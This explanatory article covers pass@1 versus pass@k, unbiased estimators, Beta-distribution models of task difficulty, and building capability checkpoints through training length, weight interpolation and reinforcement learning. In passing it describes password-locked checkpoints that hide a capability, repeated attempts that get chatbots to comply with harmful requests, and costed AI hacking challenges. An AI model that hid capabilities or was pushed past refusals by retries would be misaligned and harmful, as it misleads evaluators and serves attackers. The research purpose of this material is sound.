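# Building AI model checkpoints that rarely succeed in one attempt but often succeed in many, and reporting how they were built

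## Success in one attempt, success in many, and why checkpoints are built to separate them

Large language models, the systems behind chatbots and AI agents, choose their output partly at random, so the same model can fail a task on one attempt and complete it on the next. Most evaluations report the share of tasks a model completes when it gets one attempt at each. Researchers also measure the share it completes when it gets ten attempts, or several hundred, and the two figures often differ widely. Some research requires models with a known gap between the two.

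Mistral-Large-3, an openly available model from Mistral AI, has such a gap. In *One Success Isn't Reliability*, Li, Ko and colleagues (2026) gave it 507 office tasks, such as refunding part of an order or updating an insurance claim, and let it try each one 20 times. The model had to talk to a simulated customer, look up records with software tools and leave a database in exactly the right state, which a program checked. It succeeded in 4.66% of its attempts but completed 129 of the 507 tasks (25.44%) at least once.

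Mistral-Large-3 is too unreliable at this work for a company that needs a dependable assistant, but someone who can run it 20 times on each task and keep the run that worked could use it for a quarter of the tasks. It failed all 20 attempts at each of the other 378 tasks, though it might have succeeded with more. The one-in-twenty success rate is an average across all tasks and may not match the rate on any single one. On the 129 tasks that the model completed at least once, it succeeded in about 18% of attempts.

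### What the terms mean

A checkpoint is a copy of a model's weights (the numbers that training adjusts) saved at one point in training. One training run produces a series of checkpoints, and researchers pick from them. A capability checkpoint is a checkpoint, together with stated tools and sampling settings, that someone has made or chosen to have a specified level of success on a specified set of tasks.

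The tools and settings belong in the definition because the weights alone have no success rate. The most important sampling setting is temperature, which controls how readily the model departs from its most likely next word. *Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code* (Chen, Tworek and colleagues, 2021) introduced Codex, an early code-writing model from OpenAI. In its tests, one small version of Codex did best at a temperature of 0.2 when given a single attempt and at 0.8 when given 100. Higher temperatures make the attempts more varied, which helps when only one of them has to work. As Lambert points out in *The Evolution of Frontier Model Evaluation*, a reported single-attempt score depends on the sampling settings as well as the model.

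The per-task success rate, written p, is the probability that one attempt at a given task succeeds. It can vary widely within a benchmark. Chen and colleagues show three programming problems on which the largest Codex model had success rates of 0.9, 0.17 and 0.005. The easiest asks for a function that adds one to every number in a list, and the hardest asks for a function that unscrambles text whose letters were rearranged within groups of three.

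Pass@1 is the average of p over a set of tasks, that is, success in a single attempt. Pass@k is the average probability that at least one of k independent attempts at a task succeeds. For one task this probability is

1 − (1 − p)^k,

since (1 − p)^k is the chance that all k attempts fail. With p = 0.05, twenty attempts give a 64% chance of at least one success and a hundred give 99%. The hardest of the three Codex problems, at p = 0.005, has only a 39% chance of yielding to a hundred attempts.

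An evaluator has to calculate the probability for each task and then average. Milletarì and Kundu (2026), in *A Hierarchical Statistical Framework for Evaluating Agent Reliability*, warn that applying the formula to the overall pass@1 generally gives a different quantity. For Mistral-Large-3, whose overall pass@1 is 4.66%, the formula gives a pass@20 of 61%, but the model achieved 25%. Models with the same overall pass@1 can differ in pass@k because their successes can be spread differently across tasks.

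Pass@k also counts a task as solved even if no one could have identified the correct attempt without the answer key. A version of Codex with further training produced at least one correct program within 100 attempts for 77.5% of problems. When Chen and colleagues submitted only the attempt the model had given the highest average probability, the figure fell to 44.5%. *τ-bench* (2024) introduced pass^k, which instead requires all k attempts to succeed, for jobs such as customer service where consistency matters.

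### Estimating pass@k from a limited number of attempts

In practice nobody knows p. An evaluator runs n attempts at a task and counts c successes. Running exactly k attempts and noting whether any succeeded gives only a yes or no for each task, which makes the result noisy. Putting the observed rate c/n into the formula gives an answer that is too low on average. Chen and colleagues proposed an estimator that avoids this bias:

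1 − C(n−c, k) / C(n, k),

where C(a, b) is the number of ways to choose b items from a. The fraction is the share of all possible sets of k attempts, out of the n actually run, that contain only failures.

Suppose a model succeeds once in ten attempts at a task, and the evaluator wants to estimate pass@5. Of the C(10, 5) = 252 ways to choose five of the ten attempts, C(9, 5) = 126 leave out the success, so the estimate is 1 − 126/252 = 0.50. Plugging in p = 0.1 instead gives 1 − 0.9^5 = 0.41. This is lower because it amounts to drawing attempts with replacement, so the same failure can be drawn twice and take the place of the success.

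"Unbiased" means that the estimates would average to the true value if evaluators repeated the whole evaluation many times, but any single estimate can be far off. A model with p = 0.05 has a 60% chance of failing all ten attempts, and the estimator then returns zero for every k. Milletarì and Kundu note that this does not show the true rate is zero. The estimator also needs at least k attempts per task. With fewer, evaluators have to extrapolate. Kazdan, Sullivan and colleagues (2025) do this in *Efficient Prediction of pass@k Scaling in Large Language Models* by fitting a distribution to the success rates across tasks.

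For *Less than 70% of FrontierMath is within reach for today’s models* (2025), the research organisation Epoch AI ran OpenAI's GPT-5 32 times on each of 290 hard mathematics problems. The model solved 29% in a single run and 46% at least once. Epoch AI then gave it another 100 attempts at each of ten problems that no run had solved, and it failed every time. Even these extra attempts can't distinguish a problem the model can never solve from one it solves very rarely. If a problem takes ten steps and the model gets each step right half the time, it needs about 709 attempts for an even chance of solving the problem at least once, and Epoch AI would still count that problem as within reach. Whether a model "can" do a task therefore has no definite answer until someone specifies the number of attempts and the conditions.

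### Attempts that do not know about each other

All these formulas assume that every attempt starts afresh with the same chance of success. Kazdan and colleagues list procedures that break this assumption, such as a model reflecting on its earlier answer, a model repairing code after reading the error messages, and an attacker rewording a forbidden request after a refusal. For example, a hypothetical model that succeeds 5% of the time on its first attempt, and 30% of the time on its second after seeing what went wrong, has about a 34% chance of succeeding within two attempts. Two independent attempts at 5% would give it just under 10%. The higher figure may be the one a user cares about, but it is not pass@2, because it measures the ability to learn from failure as well as the ability to do the task.

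Within one attempt, an agent may run tests, read the errors and rewrite its code a dozen times before submitting a result. The attempts are still independent as long as each one begins from the original starting point, with no record of the earlier ones.

When the model is an agent, a record of earlier attempts can reach later ones through the environment as well as through the prompt. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) says the estimator can be used only if earlier attempts leave the external state unchanged for later ones. If the first attempt refunds an order, for example, the second attempt is a different task. For this reason, Li and colleagues reset the database before every attempt and gave each attempt its own session.

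A count of problems solved "at least once" can be mistaken for pass@k. Epoch AI's *Announcing FrontierMath Erdős* (2026) reports on 68 unsolved problems posed by the mathematician Paul Erdős. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra solved two of them in one attempt each, with a budget of $300 per attempt. Further attempts with larger budgets and varied set-ups brought the total to five. Every solution to the three added problems cost more than $300, so the larger budgets may explain the gain as well as the extra attempts do. Epoch AI excludes the further attempts from the official score.

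### Base models, further training and model organisms

A base model is the starting point for further training. It has often learned only to continue text, so it answers poorly when given a question on its own. Evaluators therefore put several worked examples before the question, so that the model continues the pattern.

Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) trains a model further to reproduce example answers. Chen and colleagues fine-tuned Codex this way on a collection of correctly written functions. Pass@1 on their 164 test problems rose from 28.8% to 37.7%, and the share solved within 100 attempts rose from 70.2% to 77.5%.

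Reinforcement learning (RL) scores a model's own attempts and trains the model to make the better ones more likely. Here the score usually comes from an automatic check, such as a program that compares the final database with the correct one. Li and colleagues used their check to train Qwen3.8-27B, a mid-sized open model, on separate tasks of the same kind, and its pass@1 rose from 51.70% to 60.78%.

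That experiment happens to have produced two checkpoints that compare differently on single and repeated attempts. When Milletarì and Kundu compared the model before and after RL, the RL-trained model's advantage was no longer statistically significant at five attempts and had almost vanished at twenty. They think RL mostly made the model more reliable on tasks it could already sometimes solve. They do not take this as a general limit, and add that a model's pass@k neither predicts nor bounds what training can achieve.

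A model organism is a model that researchers deliberately train to have a known property, so they can test their methods against a known answer. The term comes from biology, where fruit flies and mice are model organisms. A checkpoint trained to solve certain tasks once in twenty attempts would be a model organism. Mistral-Large-3 is not a model organism, but it can serve as a capability checkpoint if someone selects it for its success rate.

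### Why researchers want such checkpoints

One use of these checkpoints is to test whether an evaluation with few attempts misses a capability. If a model has a 5% chance of success on each attempt, five attempts will all fail 77% of the time, and evaluators need 59 attempts for a 95% chance of seeing a success. If the chance is 0.5%, they need about 600. Evaluators don't know these rates for a new model. With a checkpoint whose rates have already been measured over many attempts, they can run their whole procedure, including prompts and scoring, and check whether it detects the capability. The gap between one attempt and many can be large. In *Large Language Monkeys* (Brown, Juravsky and colleagues, 2024), a model fixed 15.9% of a set of real software faults in one attempt and 56% when given 250 attempts. The best single-attempt system at the time fixed 43%.

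Retries also matter for risk, because an attacker can keep trying after a failure. *How I used o3 to find CVE-2025-37899* (Heelan, 2025) describes finding a previously unknown security flaw in the Linux kernel with OpenAI's o3 model and no additional software. According to a passage that the forum user drspod quotes from the post, o3 also found a different flaw, one Heelan already knew about, in 8 of 100 runs. At that rate, 50 independent runs would have a more than 98% chance of finding it at least once. But the 100 runs also produced 28 false reports, so a person without a quick way to check them gains less than the calculation suggests. Kazdan and colleagues raise the same concern about repeated attempts for companies whose models serve hundreds of millions of people, where a very rare failure will happen to somebody. Two checkpoints with equal pass@1 and different pass@100 would let researchers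 study how much of the danger comes from retries.

Elicitation is the prompting, tooling or training meant to get the best performance from a model. When it fails to raise a score, the evaluator usually cannot tell whether the model lacked the ability or the method was too weak. When the model is a checkpoint built to have the ability, such as one that shows it only when the prompt contains a password, a failure is evidence that the method was too weak.

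The remaining reason is that RL needs some successes to learn from. Li and colleagues had the model make eight attempts at each task and compared them with one another. If all eight fail, an all-or-nothing check gives them the same score, so RL has no basis for favoring one over another. At p = 0.05, about a third of groups of eight contain a success, and at p = 0.005 only 4% do. They therefore discarded tasks that the starting model probably solved less than 8% of the time, along with those it nearly always solved. Someone who wants to study how RL behaves when success is rare needs the rarely solved tasks they discarded, and a starting checkpoint whose success rate on those tasks is low but not zero.

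Researchers can bring a model to a chosen level of success by varying how long they train it, changing the training data or objective, removing data or parts of the network, limiting the tools and compute it can use, or locking a capability it already has.

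## Specifying the target: how success must be spread over the tasks

The first step in building a capability checkpoint is to decide how often it should succeed. A target of "5% in one attempt" is not specific enough, because success can be spread over the tasks in many ways that average 5%, and these give very different results when the model gets a hundred attempts at each task.

Three hypothetical checkpoints each have a pass@1 of 5% on the same large set of tasks. The all-or-nothing checkpoint always solves 5% of the tasks and never solves the rest. The even checkpoint has a 5% chance of solving each task. The skewed checkpoint solves a few tasks fairly often, most tasks rarely and some almost never. Its success rates across tasks follow a Beta distribution (a standard family of curves for quantities between 0 and 1) with parameters 0.5 and 9.5.

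| Checkpoint | pass@1 | pass@10 | pass@100 | Tasks with p of 1% or more | Tasks with p of 20% or more |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| All-or-nothing | 5% | 5% | 5% | 5% | 5% |
| Skewed | 5% | 31% | 71% | 67% | 4% |
| Even | 5% | 40% | 99.4% | 100% | 0% |

The even checkpoint would work well for testing whether an evaluation with few attempts misses a capability. The all-or-nothing checkpoint would be useless for this, because a single attempt at each task already shows everything that checkpoint can do.

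Dragoi, Pintilie and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Pass@k*, make the same point with two models that both have a pass@1 of 50%. One has a 50% chance of solving each problem, and the other always solves half of the problems and never solves the rest. They propose reporting Cover@τ, the share of tasks with a success rate of at least τ. The last two columns of the table are Cover@0.01 and Cover@0.2.

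They also prove that pass@k is a weighted average of Cover@τ over all thresholds, with weight k(1 − τ)^(k−1). At k = 1, every threshold counts equally. At k = 100, about 95% of the weight falls on thresholds below 3%, so pass@100 mostly measures how many tasks the model can solve, even if only rarely.

### Why an even spread gives the highest pass@k

The single-task formula 1 − (1 − p)^k is concave in p, rising steeply when p is small and then flattening. With 20 attempts, raising p from 0 to 5% adds 64 percentage points to the chance of solving the task, while raising it from 5% to 10% adds only 24.

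Suppose two tasks both have p = 5%, which gives a pass@20 of 64%. Now move all the success from one task to the other, so that the rates are 0% and 10%. Pass@1 is still 5%, but pass@20 falls to 44%, the average of 0% and 88%. Reversing such a transfer raises pass@k, so for a given pass@1 the highest pass@k comes from giving every task the same rate. The lowest comes from the all-or-nothing pattern, where repeated attempts add nothing. Every checkpoint therefore satisfies

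pass@1 ≤ pass@k ≤ 1 − (1 − pass@1)^k.

A designer can use this range to reject impossible targets before training. A model with a pass@1 of 5% can have a pass@10 of at most 40%, so reaching 50% would require raising pass@1 to 6.7% or allowing 14 attempts. Mistral-Large-3's pass@20 of 25% is well below its upper limit of 61%, so its success is concentrated on a minority of the office tasks.

### The Beta model and power laws

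Levi (2024), in *A Simple Model of Inference Scaling Laws*, used the Beta distribution to describe how difficulty varies across tasks. He applied it to failure probabilities. Restated for success rates, the density of tasks at p is proportional to

p^(α−1) (1 − p)^(β−1),

and the mean, which is pass@1, equals α/(α + β). When α is below 1, the density rises without limit as p approaches zero, so there are many tasks the model almost never solves. The sum α + β sets how tightly the rates cluster around the mean. Beta(5, 95) has the same 5% mean as the skewed checkpoint's Beta(0.5, 9.5), but its rates lie close together and its pass@100 is 97%.

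In this model, the average chance of success on the next attempt, among tasks the checkpoint has already failed j times, is α/(α + β + j). For the skewed checkpoint, this is 5% on the first attempt, 2.5% after ten failures and 0.45% after a hundred. The average falls because the easier tasks drop out as they are solved, while the success rate on each task stays the same. Multiplying the average chances of failure over the first k attempts gives the share of tasks still unsolved, and pass@k is one minus that share.

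Levi fitted this model to the repeated-sampling results of Brown and colleagues. In terms of success rates, he typically found α near 0.35 and β between 2 and 20, so most tasks were hard for the models. He also multiplied the formula by a ceiling to allow for models that would never reach 100%.

A second model fitted the same curves well at large k. In that model, all tasks have the same failure rate, but attempts at a task are correlated, so each additional attempt adds less than the one before. A good fit to a pass@k curve therefore doesn't establish how success rates vary across tasks, and an evaluator has to measure the tasks individually to find out.

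Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues (2025), in *How Do Large Language Monkeys Get Their Power (Laws)?*, explained why pass@k in the same results improves much more slowly across a benchmark than on a single task. On any one task, the chance that all k attempts fail shrinks exponentially with k. Averaged over a benchmark, −log(pass@k) often follows a power law, meaning it is proportional to k^(−b) for some constant b. When pass@k is close to 1, −log(pass@k) is nearly equal to the share of tasks left unsolved.

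The power law arises because a benchmark contains some tasks with extremely low success rates. For each of these tasks, the chance that every attempt fails falls exponentially with the number of attempts, k, but so slowly that these tasks dominate the average once the easier ones are solved. Schaeffer and colleagues proved that, for large k and under mild mathematical conditions, the power law with exponent b appears if and only if the density of single-attempt success rates, p, is proportional to p^(b−1) near zero.

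The skewed checkpoint has b = 0.5, so quadrupling the attempts from 100 to 400 roughly halves the share of tasks left unsolved, from 29% to 15%. The even checkpoint has no tasks with a success rate near zero, and the same increase cuts its unsolved share from 0.6% to about one in a billion.

They checked this on measured success rates for Pythia, a family of open research models, on 128 mathematics problems, and on rates for getting several chatbots to comply with 159 harmful requests. Most of the distributions had the predicted tail near zero. Llama 3 8B, a small model from Meta, was an exception. It complied with every request within the allowed number of attempts. Its distribution had no such tail, and its curve rose faster than a power law.

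The shape of the distribution of p near zero therefore controls pass@k at large k. Moving a task from p = 0.3 to p = 0.6 raises pass@1 but barely changes pass@100. The theorem covers only tasks with p above zero. If a fifth of the tasks have p = 0, pass@k levels off at 80%.

### Predicting pass@k from few attempts

A designer who has to compare dozens of candidate checkpoints can rarely afford to measure pass@1000 directly. Kazdan and colleagues developed a cheaper method with three steps:

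- Spend each new attempt on the task with the fewest successes so far. If several tasks tie, choose the one with the fewest attempts.
- Find the α and β that make the observed counts of successes and failures most likely, assuming that the success rates follow a Beta distribution.
- Calculate pass@k from the fitted distribution.

The first step concentrates effort on hard tasks, because easy ones provide little information about pass@k at large k. The second step uses the raw counts, so it can handle tasks with no successes and tasks with different numbers of attempts. The older approach, which fits a straight line to pass@k on logarithmic axes, often predicted success rates above 100% in the paper's tests.

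In one simulation, they drew success rates for 64 tasks uniformly between 0 and 1 and used 256 attempts in total to predict pass@1000. The mean squared error was 0.000006, or a typical error of about a quarter of a percentage point. The estimator of Schaeffer and colleagues, with attempts divided equally among the tasks, had a mean squared error of 0.030, or a typical error of about 17 points. Most of the improvement came from the new fitting method, which reduced the mean squared error to 0.000017 even with attempts divided equally.

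This simulation favored the method, because a uniform distribution is itself a Beta distribution and the true pass@1000 was about 99.9%. The tests on real models are more informative. Kazdan and colleagues took existing records of 10,000 attempts per problem in programming, mathematics and harmful requests, made predictions from a small part of each record, and compared them with the full record. Their predictions were the most accurate across models and datasets, and for some models the squared error was less than a tenth of that of the other methods. They could not easily isolate the benefit of the first step on these data.

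The method can still fail if the real distribution isn't close to a Beta. Kazdan and colleagues simulated a case in which half the tasks had p = 0.3 and half were impossible, so that pass@1000 was 50%. With attempts divided equally, their estimator overestimated success because it did not distinguish impossible tasks from hard ones. Concentrating attempts on the unsolved half largely fixed this. Capability checkpoints are especially likely to have this problem, since researchers have measured two-peaked distributions developing during fine-tuning. A prediction is good enough for choosing among candidates, but researchers should measure pass@k for the checkpoint they finally use.

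### Writing the specification

A usable specification lists the tasks, the sampling settings, a value of k, target ranges for pass@1 and pass@k, and the intended histogram of p. For the skewed checkpoint, the targets on 500 listed programming tasks might be pass@1 between 4% and 6%, pass@100 between 66% and 76%, about a third of tasks with p below 1%, and no more than 6% of tasks with p above 20%.

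The histogram is necessary because two points on the pass@k curve don't determine the rest of it. For example, two invented distributions both match Mistral-Large-3's pass@1 and pass@20. The first is a Beta distribution with α = 0.126 and β = 2.58, which implies a pass@100 of about 38%, so further attempts would keep solving new tasks. In the second, the model succeeds 18% of the time on 26% of the tasks and never on the others, so its pass@100 is only 26% and attempts beyond the 20th would solve almost no new tasks.

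Later users can also use a histogram to check whether the checkpoint suits a different k. *When RLVR Shrinks the Reasoning Boundary* (2026) recommends reporting pass@k at 1, 4, 16, 64 and 256 attempts, because further training can raise pass@1 while lowering pass@256. These figures are a useful supplement, but they are averages over tasks, so they don't show which tasks the model solves.

The specification should state whether the bands apply only to the listed tasks or to tasks of that kind in general. More attempts can make the estimate for the listed tasks as precise as needed, but the precision of the general estimate also depends on how many tasks there are and how much p varies across them. Milletarì and Kundu give the variance of the average as the variance of p across tasks plus the average sampling variance per task, all divided by the number of tasks. With 500 tasks and 64 attempts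 at each, the standard error of pass@1 for new tasks is 0.12 percentage points for the even checkpoint, 0.32 for the skewed one and 0.97 for the all-or-nothing one. A band of 4% to 6% is therefore generous for the even checkpoint and too tight for the all-or-nothing one.

### Checking the histogram

Observed success rates look more spread out than the true ones. Every task has p = 0.05 for the even checkpoint, but if an evaluator gives it 20 attempts at each task, about 36% of tasks will show no successes and about 8% will show three or more. Someone who took these results literally would wrongly conclude that some tasks were impossible for the model and others fairly easy. A better check is to calculate the success counts that the target distribution would produce with the same number of attempts, and compare them with the observed counts.

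The same noise affects anyone who assembles a task set by keeping tasks with a suitable measured success rate, because some of those tasks qualify by luck. For the skewed checkpoint, tasks with 4 successes in 20 attempts have an average true rate of 15%, not the measured 20%. The evaluator therefore needs a fresh set of attempts to measure the rates of the selected tasks.

Tasks with no successes need the most care. If a model fails 64 times out of 64, the evaluator can say with 95% confidence only that p is below about 4.6%, the rate at which 64 straight failures would happen 5% of the time. A task with p = 4.6% has a pass@100 of 99%, so 64 failures don't rule out near-certain success in 100 attempts. Showing with the same confidence that a single task has a pass@100 below 5% would take about 5,840 straight failures. Standard error formulas don't capture this uncertainty because, as Milletarì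 and Kundu point out, they give an error of zero when the observed rate is zero.

Evaluators can conclude much more about a group of tasks than about a single task. Suppose the all-or-nothing checkpoint has 100 tasks, the designer named 95 of them in advance as unsolvable, and the model fails all 64 attempts at each of those 95. Those 6,080 failures put the group's average p below 0.05%. For a given average p, pass@k is highest when every task has the same p, so the group's pass@100 must be below 4.9%. The argument fails if the evaluator picks the 95 tasks after seeing which ones had no successes, because that selects tasks on which the model was unlucky.

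Another approach uses the results on the other tasks to help estimate each task's success rate. *When Does Longer Reasoning Help?* (2026) fits one Beta(α, β) distribution to 57 problems, then updates it for each problem, giving Beta(α + u, β + m − u) after u successes in m attempts. For a task that the skewed checkpoint failed in all 64 attempts, this gives Beta(0.5, 73.5), which has a mean of 0.7% and implies a 35% chance of at least one success in the next hundred attempts. The 35% depends on the fitted distribution being right, and if the designer had made the task impossible, the true chance would be zero.

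### Success by guessing

A checkpoint can meet a pass@k target without having the intended ability. Random guessing on four-option questions gives p = 0.25 on each and a pass@10 of 94%. Dragoi and colleagues found a less obvious case in a set of probability problems whose correct answers took only 30 different values. The small open model Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct solved every problem when given 8,192 attempts at each. Random guessing among 30 equally likely values would give a pass@1 of 3.3% and a pass@100 of 97%, close to the profile of the even checkpoint.

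On a harder version of these problems, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct overtook versions trained with RL when every model had many attempts. Its share of solved problems fell sharply when Dragoi and colleagues counted a problem as solved only if at least 2.5% of the attempts at it succeeded. They take this as evidence that pass@k overstated the model's reasoning ability.

A minimum success rate is a poor way to exclude lucky guesses when checkpoints are meant to succeed rarely, because it also removes tasks that the model solves properly once in a hundred attempts. It is safer to use tasks that can't be solved by guessing, such as writing programs that must pass many tests. If the answers are short, the designer should at least report the pass@1 and pass@k that guessing would achieve.

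### Choosing k, and what a success costs

Brooker, an engineer at Amazon Web Services who works on AI agents, objects to pass@k more generally in *Pass@k is Mostly Bunk*. He points out that a 20-sided die, where success means rolling one chosen number, has a pass@1 of 5% and a pass@100 of 99.4%, the same as the even checkpoint. He argues that almost any model looks impressive at some fairly low k, but a person who tried ten times and succeeded once would call the product junk. He accepts pass@k only where tasks are simple, automatic checks are reliable and no human has to wait for the result.

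He is right that a high pass@k alone is weak evidence of usefulness. But capability checkpoints are used to study the gap between pass@1 and pass@k, so the specification includes both. His objection still limits the choice of k, which should match the number of attempts someone would really make, and that person must be able to recognise the successful one. A programmer with a good set of tests might run 100 attempts overnight, but a customer asking for a refund won't, so pass@100 doesn't reflect how refund requests are handled in practice.

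One way to set k is by cost. Irregular's *When Success Rates Mislead* proposes reporting the expected cost per success, which is the total cost of all attempts divided by the number of successes. If an attempt costs $2 and p is 0.05, a success costs $40 on average. An attacker who wants a 95% chance of at least one success must budget $118 for 59 attempts. The price of an attempt depends on how much text the model may generate and how many tool calls it may make.

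Irregular tests AI models' hacking abilities. On one of its challenges, which involved a misused encryption scheme, a leading model succeeded in 1.7% of runs at $3.81 per run, or $224 per success. On another, which involved moving through a network and exploiting a known flaw, it succeeded in 4.16% of runs at about $40 per run, or $965 per success. Irregular argues that evaluators should treat such challenges as practically solved, since many criminals could afford these sums.

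This applies to attackers who can choose among many targets and lose little when they fail. Irregular excludes operations against a single well-defended target, where one failed attempt may alert the defenders and prevent further attempts. In such operations, k may be 1 or 2 whatever the cost.

Irregular treats zero successes as a likely limit of the model's capability, and asks evaluators to report how much they spent before giving up. The amount matters because 64 failures at $2 an attempt cost $128 but cannot rule out a success rate of 4.6%, at which a success would cost about $44 on average.

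The expected cost also depends on whether the user needs a particular task solved. *More Bang for the Buck* (Meir, Keidar and colleagues, 2026) compares two ways of spending a fixed number of attempts on a large pool of tasks: retrying each task until the model solves it, or moving to the next task after every failure and returning to the unsolved ones later. The paper proves that the second solves the most tasks, at an average of 1/pass@1 attempts per solved task while untried tasks remain. At $2 an attempt, that is $40 per solved task for each of the three checkpoints.

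Someone who needs one particular task solved faces very different costs depending on the checkpoint. The even checkpoint still costs $40 on average. The all-or-nothing checkpoint either solves the task for $2 or cannot solve it at all. With the skewed checkpoint, half of the tasks cost more than about $80 each on average, and about 11% cost more than $2,000. The average cost over all its tasks is infinite. Meir and colleagues show that this happens whenever the power-law exponent is below 1.

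## Training length and weight interpolation

The way to reach a target for pass@1 and pass@k with the least compute is to save checkpoints throughout an ordinary training run and pick one that fits. This works because pass@1 usually keeps rising during training while pass@k at large k levels off or falls, so each stopping point gives a different pair of values.

### Stopping supervised fine-tuning early or late

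Dang, Baek and colleagues (2025), in *Weight Ensembling Improves Reasoning in Language Models*, measured pass@1 and pass@k during SFT of two small open models, Gemma-2-2B and Qwen-2.5-0.5B. They trained on 30,000 rephrased mathematics problems for 10 epochs (passes through the data) and sampled 100 solutions to each test problem. Pass@1 kept improving with more training, but pass@4 and pass@32 peaked much earlier.

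They calculated pass@k by putting the observed success rates into the single-task formula instead of using the unbiased estimator, so their figures are somewhat too low on average, especially for rarely solved problems. Early checkpoints probably have more of these problems, so their advantage at 32 attempts may be larger than reported.

Pass@k fell because success became more unevenly spread. As SFT went on, the success rates on individual problems split towards 0 and 1. Dang and colleagues prove that, for k of 2 or more,

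pass@k ≤ 1 − [(1 − pass@1)² + Var(p)]^(k/2),

where Var(p) is the variance of the success rates across tasks. At k = 2 the two sides are equal. Suppose training raises pass@1 from 50% to 60% but also raises the variance from 0.05 to 0.20. Pass@2 then falls from 70% to 64%.

The split comes from diversity collapse, in which a model's varied attempts at a task narrow to a few near-identical ones. Dang and colleagues compared the 100 solutions to each problem by their final answers, their sequences of arithmetic steps and their meaning. The solutions grew more alike on all three measures with longer SFT. A model that almost always gives the same answer to a problem has a success rate near 1 if that answer is right and near 0 if it is wrong.

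They reproduced the pattern in a simple linear classifier. Once it separates its training examples correctly, further training only makes it more confident, and its probabilities on test examples move towards 0 and 1 whether or not its predictions are correct. They think something similar happens in language models, but they haven't proved it.

The narrowing can start very early in training. Sha, Tan and Simchi-Levi (2026), in *When Reasoning Narrows the Move*, fine-tuned the open model Qwen3-8B on four variants of tic-tac-toe, in which a solver can list every optimal move. They tested several checkpoints from each run on 200 board positions, with eight attempts per position. In most runs, the variety of moves dropped sharply within the first few epochs, faster than accuracy rose.

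Some loss of variety is unavoidable, since a more accurate player makes fewer bad moves. Sha and colleagues therefore calculated the greatest variety possible at each level of accuracy. The fine-tuned models' variety was well below this limit, especially when each training position came with only one of its optimal moves.

Pass@k does not always fall. Dang and colleagues trained a larger model, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, for five epochs on 114,000 problems in mathematics, science and programming. Its pass@16 and pass@32 on competition mathematics rose more slowly after a while but never dropped. A designer therefore can't assume that a peak seen in one run will appear in another.

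### Averaging an early and a late checkpoint

A training run passes through only one series of checkpoints. Weight interpolation produces others by averaging the weights of two checkpoints in a chosen proportion:

w = δ · w_early + (1 − δ) · w_late.

A weight that is 0.2 in the early checkpoint and 0.6 in the late one becomes 0.4 at δ = 0.5 and 0.52 at δ = 0.2. Interpolation produces a single model of the same size and requires no further training.

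WiSE-FT, an earlier method, averages the weights of a fine-tuned model with those of the model before fine-tuning. Dang and colleagues instead used the checkpoint from the end of the first epoch as the early checkpoint, and tried values of δ from 0.1 to 0.9. They didn't test extrapolation past either checkpoint.

Some intermediate values of δ gave a higher pass@1 than the last checkpoint and a higher pass@k than the early one, so δ did not simply trade one measure against the other. With δ fixed at 0.5, pass@1 and pass@k both kept rising as the late checkpoint trained for longer. The averaged Gemma model did 5–7% better than the last checkpoint on a set of 500 mathematics problems when a majority vote or a separate scoring model chose among several answers.

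Performance does not change evenly as δ moves from one end of its range to the other. Pass@1 may be higher in the middle than at either end, so a designer who wants a model that rarely succeeds in one attempt cannot count on finding it there, and each value of δ needs to be measured separately.

Interpolation is better suited to making two checkpoints with the same pass@1 and different pass@k, which are needed to study the danger from retries. If pass@1 rises above the late checkpoint's level at some δ and ends below it at the early checkpoint, it must return to that level somewhere between that δ and the early checkpoint. The averaged model at that point has the same pass@1 as the late checkpoint and probably a higher pass@k.

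Dang and colleagues tested the method on mathematics, using models with 0.5 to 7 billion weights and two checkpoints from the same run. They leave open whether it has other limits at larger scale.

### Why raising the temperature is not equivalent

Raising the sampling temperature also makes attempts more varied, and it needs no new checkpoint. Dang and colleagues tried temperatures from 0.7 to 1.6 on the Gemma checkpoints. Higher temperatures raised pass@k, but never to the level of the final averaged model.

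Sampling from the last checkpoint at a temperature of 1.5 brought the success rates on individual problems closer together, which raises pass@k, but it also lowered the average rate because the model made more mistakes. A sampling method that excludes very unlikely words did not solve the problem either. Weight interpolation brought the rates closer together and raised the average.

Sampling also wastes attempts on repeated answers. For Gemma on school mathematics problems, the best pass@2 with ordinary sampling was 57%. Submitting the model's two most probable distinct answers instead would raise it to 76%. With four attempts, the corresponding figures were 67% and 83%.

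Any later user can change the temperature, and the checkpoint's success rates change with it. But interpolation changes the weights, so its effect carries over when someone trains the checkpoint further. In Dang and colleagues' experiments, RL that began from the averaged model reached a higher pass@1 with less data than RL that began from an early or a late SFT checkpoint.

### Where a model loses its variety

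Commercial models usually go through several stages of further training. In *Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?*, Karouzos, Tan and Aletras (2026) studied these stages using Olmo 3, an open model family whose developers publish a checkpoint after each stage. They tested 13 checkpoints on 15 kinds of task, generated 16 outputs per prompt, and measured how much the outputs differed in meaning.

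The Think models first train on 2.3 million examples of written reasoning produced by two other models. This SFT stage removed 62% of the base model's variety, and later stages changed little. The Instruct models, which train on a broader mix of sources, lost 38% in SFT and another 23 points in preference training, in which a model learns from pairs of better and worse answers. Both lines kept about a third of the base model's variety, while another line that went straight from the base model to RL kept 93%.

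The comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the training data, because the Instruct models started from the Think SFT checkpoint, which had already lost variety. It does show that the training stage matters as well as the number of steps. Karouzos and colleagues also made the Think models answer without written reasoning. Accuracy fell on the harder tasks, but variety did not recover, so the narrowing comes from the weights and not just the output format.

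A loss of variety does not always lower pass@k. Each Olmo checkpoint solved 94–97% of school mathematics problems within 16 attempts. In one attempt, the RL-only models solved 49–61%, the base model 56% and the final Think model 93%. A researcher could therefore choose two published Olmo checkpoints with almost the same pass@16 but very different pass@1.

On HumanEval, the 164 programming problems that Chen and colleagues introduced with Codex, the Think model scored higher with one attempt (87.7% vs. 81.2%), but the Instruct model scored higher with 16 attempts (98.2% vs. 95.7%). This reversal is weak evidence because the gap at 16 attempts is about four problems and some of the benchmark's problems overlap with the training data.

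### Reinforcement learning and the base model's late lead

RL produces the same divergence between pass@1 and pass@k, and larger experiments have measured it. In *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025) compared models before and after RL on mathematics, programming and visual reasoning, with up to 1,024 attempts per problem. The RL-trained models did better with few attempts, but the original models overtook them over tens or hundreds of attempts. On one mathematics benchmark, a base model with 32 billion weights led its RL-trained version by about 9 percentage points at 128 attempts.

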